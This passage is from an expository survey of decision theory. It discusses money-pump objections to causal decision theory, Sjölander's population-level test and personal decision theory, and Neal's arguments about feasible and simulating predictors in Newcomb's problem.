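If the buyer could toss a coin whose outcome the seller couldn't predict, she would get a full box at least half the time and make an average profit of at least 50 cents. The scheme therefore assumes that she can't randomise. Alternatively, the seller could deter her by leaving both boxes empty after predicting that she will toss a coin.

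Causal theorists can reply that the buyer loses because the seller has better information, just as a poker player loses to someone who can see her cards, and that the buyer could have made $2 by picking the other box. But a poker player who knows that her opponent can see her cards should leave the table, and the buyer could also leave without paying. The buyer's loss also isn't due to bad luck in what the seller offered, since at least one box is always full.

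The guaranteed loss of 20 cents is weaker evidence against CDT than it first appears. Paying is sensible if the agent can't stop herself from buying later, so the case still depends on whether buying is irrational. An evidential agent will also pay to protect herself from a later choice, as in the earlier example where she paid not to see inside the opaque box. *Frustration and Delay* describes a causal agent who turns down a free $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

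Spencer and Wells's restricted rule avoids the average loss of 25 cents. If the buyer supposes she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she supposes she will buy neither, both look worth buying. No option is stable, so their rule doesn't require her to buy. Defenders of two-boxing can therefore accept Oesterheld and Conitzer's objection to CDT's general rule without giving up their answer to Newcomb's problem.

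### Making everyone follow one theory

People who argue about who ends up richer rarely specify which groups they are comparing. Sjölander proposes a precise test, from the point of view of a policymaker who could make a whole population follow one decision theory, for example through education. By this test, the best theory is the one that would produce the highest average utility.

In the lesion example, average utility would be −20 if everyone followed CDT and smoked, and −30 if everyone followed EDT and abstained, because the policy wouldn't change who has the lesion. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT whenever agents have correct beliefs about their population and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts.

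Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, since the predictor may be able to detect which theory people follow. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows CDT, they all take both boxes and each gains x. But suppose this also raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by Δ, compared with everyone following EDT. The average then falls by Δ × z. CDT does better if:

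**Δ < x/z**

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on people's age and sex, changing their decision theory won't change its forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If changing the theory raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, Δ is 0.8 and EDT does better by $799,000.

The result assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. It also shows that a predictor's accuracy isn't enough to determine which theory does better. A predictor could be 90% accurate in today's population by using people's backgrounds, but still make the same predictions if a new course in decision theory changed how they choose.

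Two-boxers can accept all of this and still take both boxes. The policymaker acts before the forecast and may be able to change it, while someone facing the boxes can't change the prediction. Sjölander's test shows which theory to teach, but we need a further argument that an agent should follow that theory after the predictor has filled the boxes. FDT includes a similar comparison by intervening on the agent's decision procedure.

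Sjölander also introduces *personal decision theory*, in which an agent maximises her own counterfactual utility instead of the population average. If smoking would be better for 70% of people and worse for the other 30%, everyone smokes under CDT, but only the 70% smoke under personal decision theory. Personal decision theory does at least as well as every other theory if theories affect utility only through acts and each agent knows exactly what each act would do for her. The second condition is demanding, since it leaves the agent with no uncertainty about her own results. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows personal decision theory takes both boxes, and does as well as a causal agent if the predictor treats the two alike.

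### Feasible and simulating predictors

The answer to Newcomb's problem may also depend on how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from leaving this vague. Ahmed has called even a 90% accurate predictor science fiction. Neal replies that the predictor doesn't need to be nearly that accurate, since EDT recommends one box at just over 50% accuracy. He argues that a predictor could reach useful accuracy with present technology by examining people and looking for statistical patterns in their histories.

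Neal thinks that once we picture such a predictor at work, it is clear that a person should take both boxes. She has plenty of time to think after the predictor fills them, but nothing she thinks can change what is inside. To strengthen this intuition, he compares the problem with a simpler "impersonal" version that he considers closer to everyday causal reasoning. He applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma and to voting in large elections, and concludes that CDT correctly recommends not cooperating and not voting, given the usual assumptions about people's motives.

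The example is a real Newcomb problem only if nothing the participant knows about herself, including which way she is leaning, changes how likely the forecast is to be right given her choice. A supporter of the tickle defence would deny that a reflective person could be in that position. Someone who accepts the set-up but still prefers one box could say that a realistic mechanism doesn't alter the probabilities EDT uses. Neal's case for two boxes therefore depends on readers sharing his causal intuition about the concrete example.

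He reaches the opposite answer for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, in which having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. A participant then couldn't tell whether she was real or simulated. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT can recommend one-boxing.

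Suppose she has credence s that she is the simulation, and values money for the real participant as much as money for herself. If she is the simulation, choosing one box gets the real participant an extra $1,000,000. If she is the real participant, choosing one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is better under CDT if s × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × 1,000, so s only has to be above 1/1,001. At s = 0.5, one-boxing is better by $499,500 in expectation.

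This calculation holds only if she cares what happens to the real participant and takes seriously the possibility that she is simulated. If she cares only about money she herself will receive, and a simulation receives none, she has no causal reason to give up the $1,000. Neal also considers a predictor that runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of the same person, and finds that she may then do best by choosing randomly between one box and two.
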